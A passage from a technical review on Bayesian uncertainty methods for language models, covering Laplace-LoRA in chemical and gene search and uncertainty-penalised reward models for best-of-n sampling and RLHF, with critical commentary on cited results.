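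They then applied Laplace-LoRA to T5 and T5-Chem, training a new adapter after each measurement. This improved the search on most problems for both models, but made little difference on some and made T5-Chem worse on the solar-cell problem. General-purpose models were therefore useful only after fine-tuning, and the best results came from a fine-tuned chemistry model. But fine-tuning changes the features and the uncertainty together. The main comparisons don't include a fine-tuned point estimate that always picks the molecule with the highest prediction, so we can't tell from them how much the posterior over the adapter helped.

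In a clearer comparison, Ranković and Schwaller (*GOLLuM*, 2025) trained a language model jointly with a Gaussian process to find good conditions for a chemical reaction. After 50 rounds, the search had found 43 per cent of the reactions in the top 5 per cent, compared with 24 per cent using fixed features from a language model. Joint training gives the Gaussian process features that better reflect which reactions behave alike, and this seems to explain most of the gain.

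#### When the search does no better than chance

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, looked for genes that have a particular effect on a cell when switched off. In each of five rounds, each method chose 128 genes from more than 18,000. A Gaussian process and a linear model that adds a bonus for uncertainty both used a language model's features. The alternative was a language model agent that read the results so far in its prompt and named the next genes to try.

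The table gives the number of effective genes found in five datasets. The first row is calculated from the number of effective genes in each dataset, assuming a pool of 18,000.

| Method | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 23 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Gaussian process | 148 | 23 | 22 | 28 | 30 |
| Linear model, Llama-3.1-8B features | 35 | 72 | 38 | 39 | 42 |
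| Agent, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 44 | 32 | 23 | 44 |
| Agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59 | 79 | 44 | 32 | 52 |
| Agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled results | 58 | 79 | 42 | 34 | 58 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the statistical methods consistently beat the agents, but their figures support this less clearly. The Gaussian process found far more genes than the others on IL2 but did worse than chance on the other four datasets. Its figures are also identical for features from two different language models, which suggests an error. The linear model beat chance on all five datasets, but by a wide margin only on IFNG.

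The agents did not use the results. When the researchers shuffled the results, pairing each gene with another gene's result, the agents did about as well as before. Their success therefore came from the language model's prior knowledge of genes. On three of the five datasets, agents relying on that knowledge did better than an uncertainty-guided search that used a smaller model's features. Newer language models may learn better from results in the prompt.

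Gupta and colleagues report that a simple method without any posterior matched or beat the statistical methods. It asks the language model to name five genes, then tests the genes whose features are closest to those of the named genes.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest reward. Increasing $n$ improves the chosen answer at first, but it also raises the chance that the reward model overrates one of the answers, often one unlike anything in the preference data. Overconfidence far from the training data does direct harm here, because choosing the highest reward favours the answers that the model overrates most.

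Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model and subtracted a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) - k\,\Lambda(x, y)$$

Here $r$ is the predicted reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\Lambda$ is its variance and $k$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one answer has a reward of 4 and a variance of 3, and another has a reward of 3 and a variance of 0.5. With $k = 0.5$, the penalised rewards are 2.5 and 2.75, so the second answer ranks higher.

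Neither temperature scaling nor a posterior that gives every answer the same variance could change which answer is chosen. So if the penalty improves the choice, the variance must carry useful information about individual answers.

Yang and colleagues treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true measure of quality and used its outputs to train a reward model with 70 million parameters. They then used the small model to choose among up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. When they used only the small model's reward, the quality of the chosen answers rose and then fell as $n$ grew. The uncertainty penalty considerably reduced this decline. An ensemble of reward models also did much better than a single one, and an ensemble with the Laplace penalty did better still.

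This is some of the best evidence that a posterior over adapter weights does more than make predictions less confident. But the judge was also a model, and the small reward model was tiny even for 2024. The comparison also omits penalties that take less compute, such as those on an answer's length or its distance from the training data. The paper claims in its conclusion that there is a similar benefit when the reward model is used to train the language model by reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-$n$ sampling.

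Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a reason for penalising the variance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a term with weight $\beta$ usually keeps the language model close to its starting point. They show that a cautious learner should then replace an uncertain reward with

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr]$$

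If the reward is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, this equals $m - v/(2\beta)$, which is the penalty above with $k = 1/(2\beta)$. The penalty should be larger when the language model is freer to move away from its starting point. The formula approaches the average of the possible rewards as $\beta$ grows and the worst of them as $\beta$ shrinks.

A penalty of this kind doesn't need a distribution over weights. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose features lie far from those of the answers the language model gave after supervised fine-tuning. It measures this with a Mahalanobis-type distance, like the one Uppaal and colleagues used. This distance would be a natural baseline for a Bayesian reward model.

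The choice of pretrained model may matter more than the choice of uncertainty method. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared dropout, a linear head with a Laplace approximation, and two kinds of ensemble on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The model's size and starting point had the largest effect, and methods that use frozen features improved greatly when they started with a model already trained on 26 million preference pairs. The linear head did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small output networks beat it on one of the three training sets.

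*RewardUQ* also points out that an ensemble can appear uncertain even when its members agree on how answers compare. The training loss depends only on differences between rewards, so one member might score two answers 1 and 3 while another scores them 11 and 13. Both prefer the second answer by the same amount, yet each answer's reward has a standard deviation of about 7 across the two members. The study therefore trains its ensembles with an extra term that keeps rewards centred on zero. It measures accuracy and calibration on preference data, but doesn't test whether any of the methods leads a language model to give better answers.
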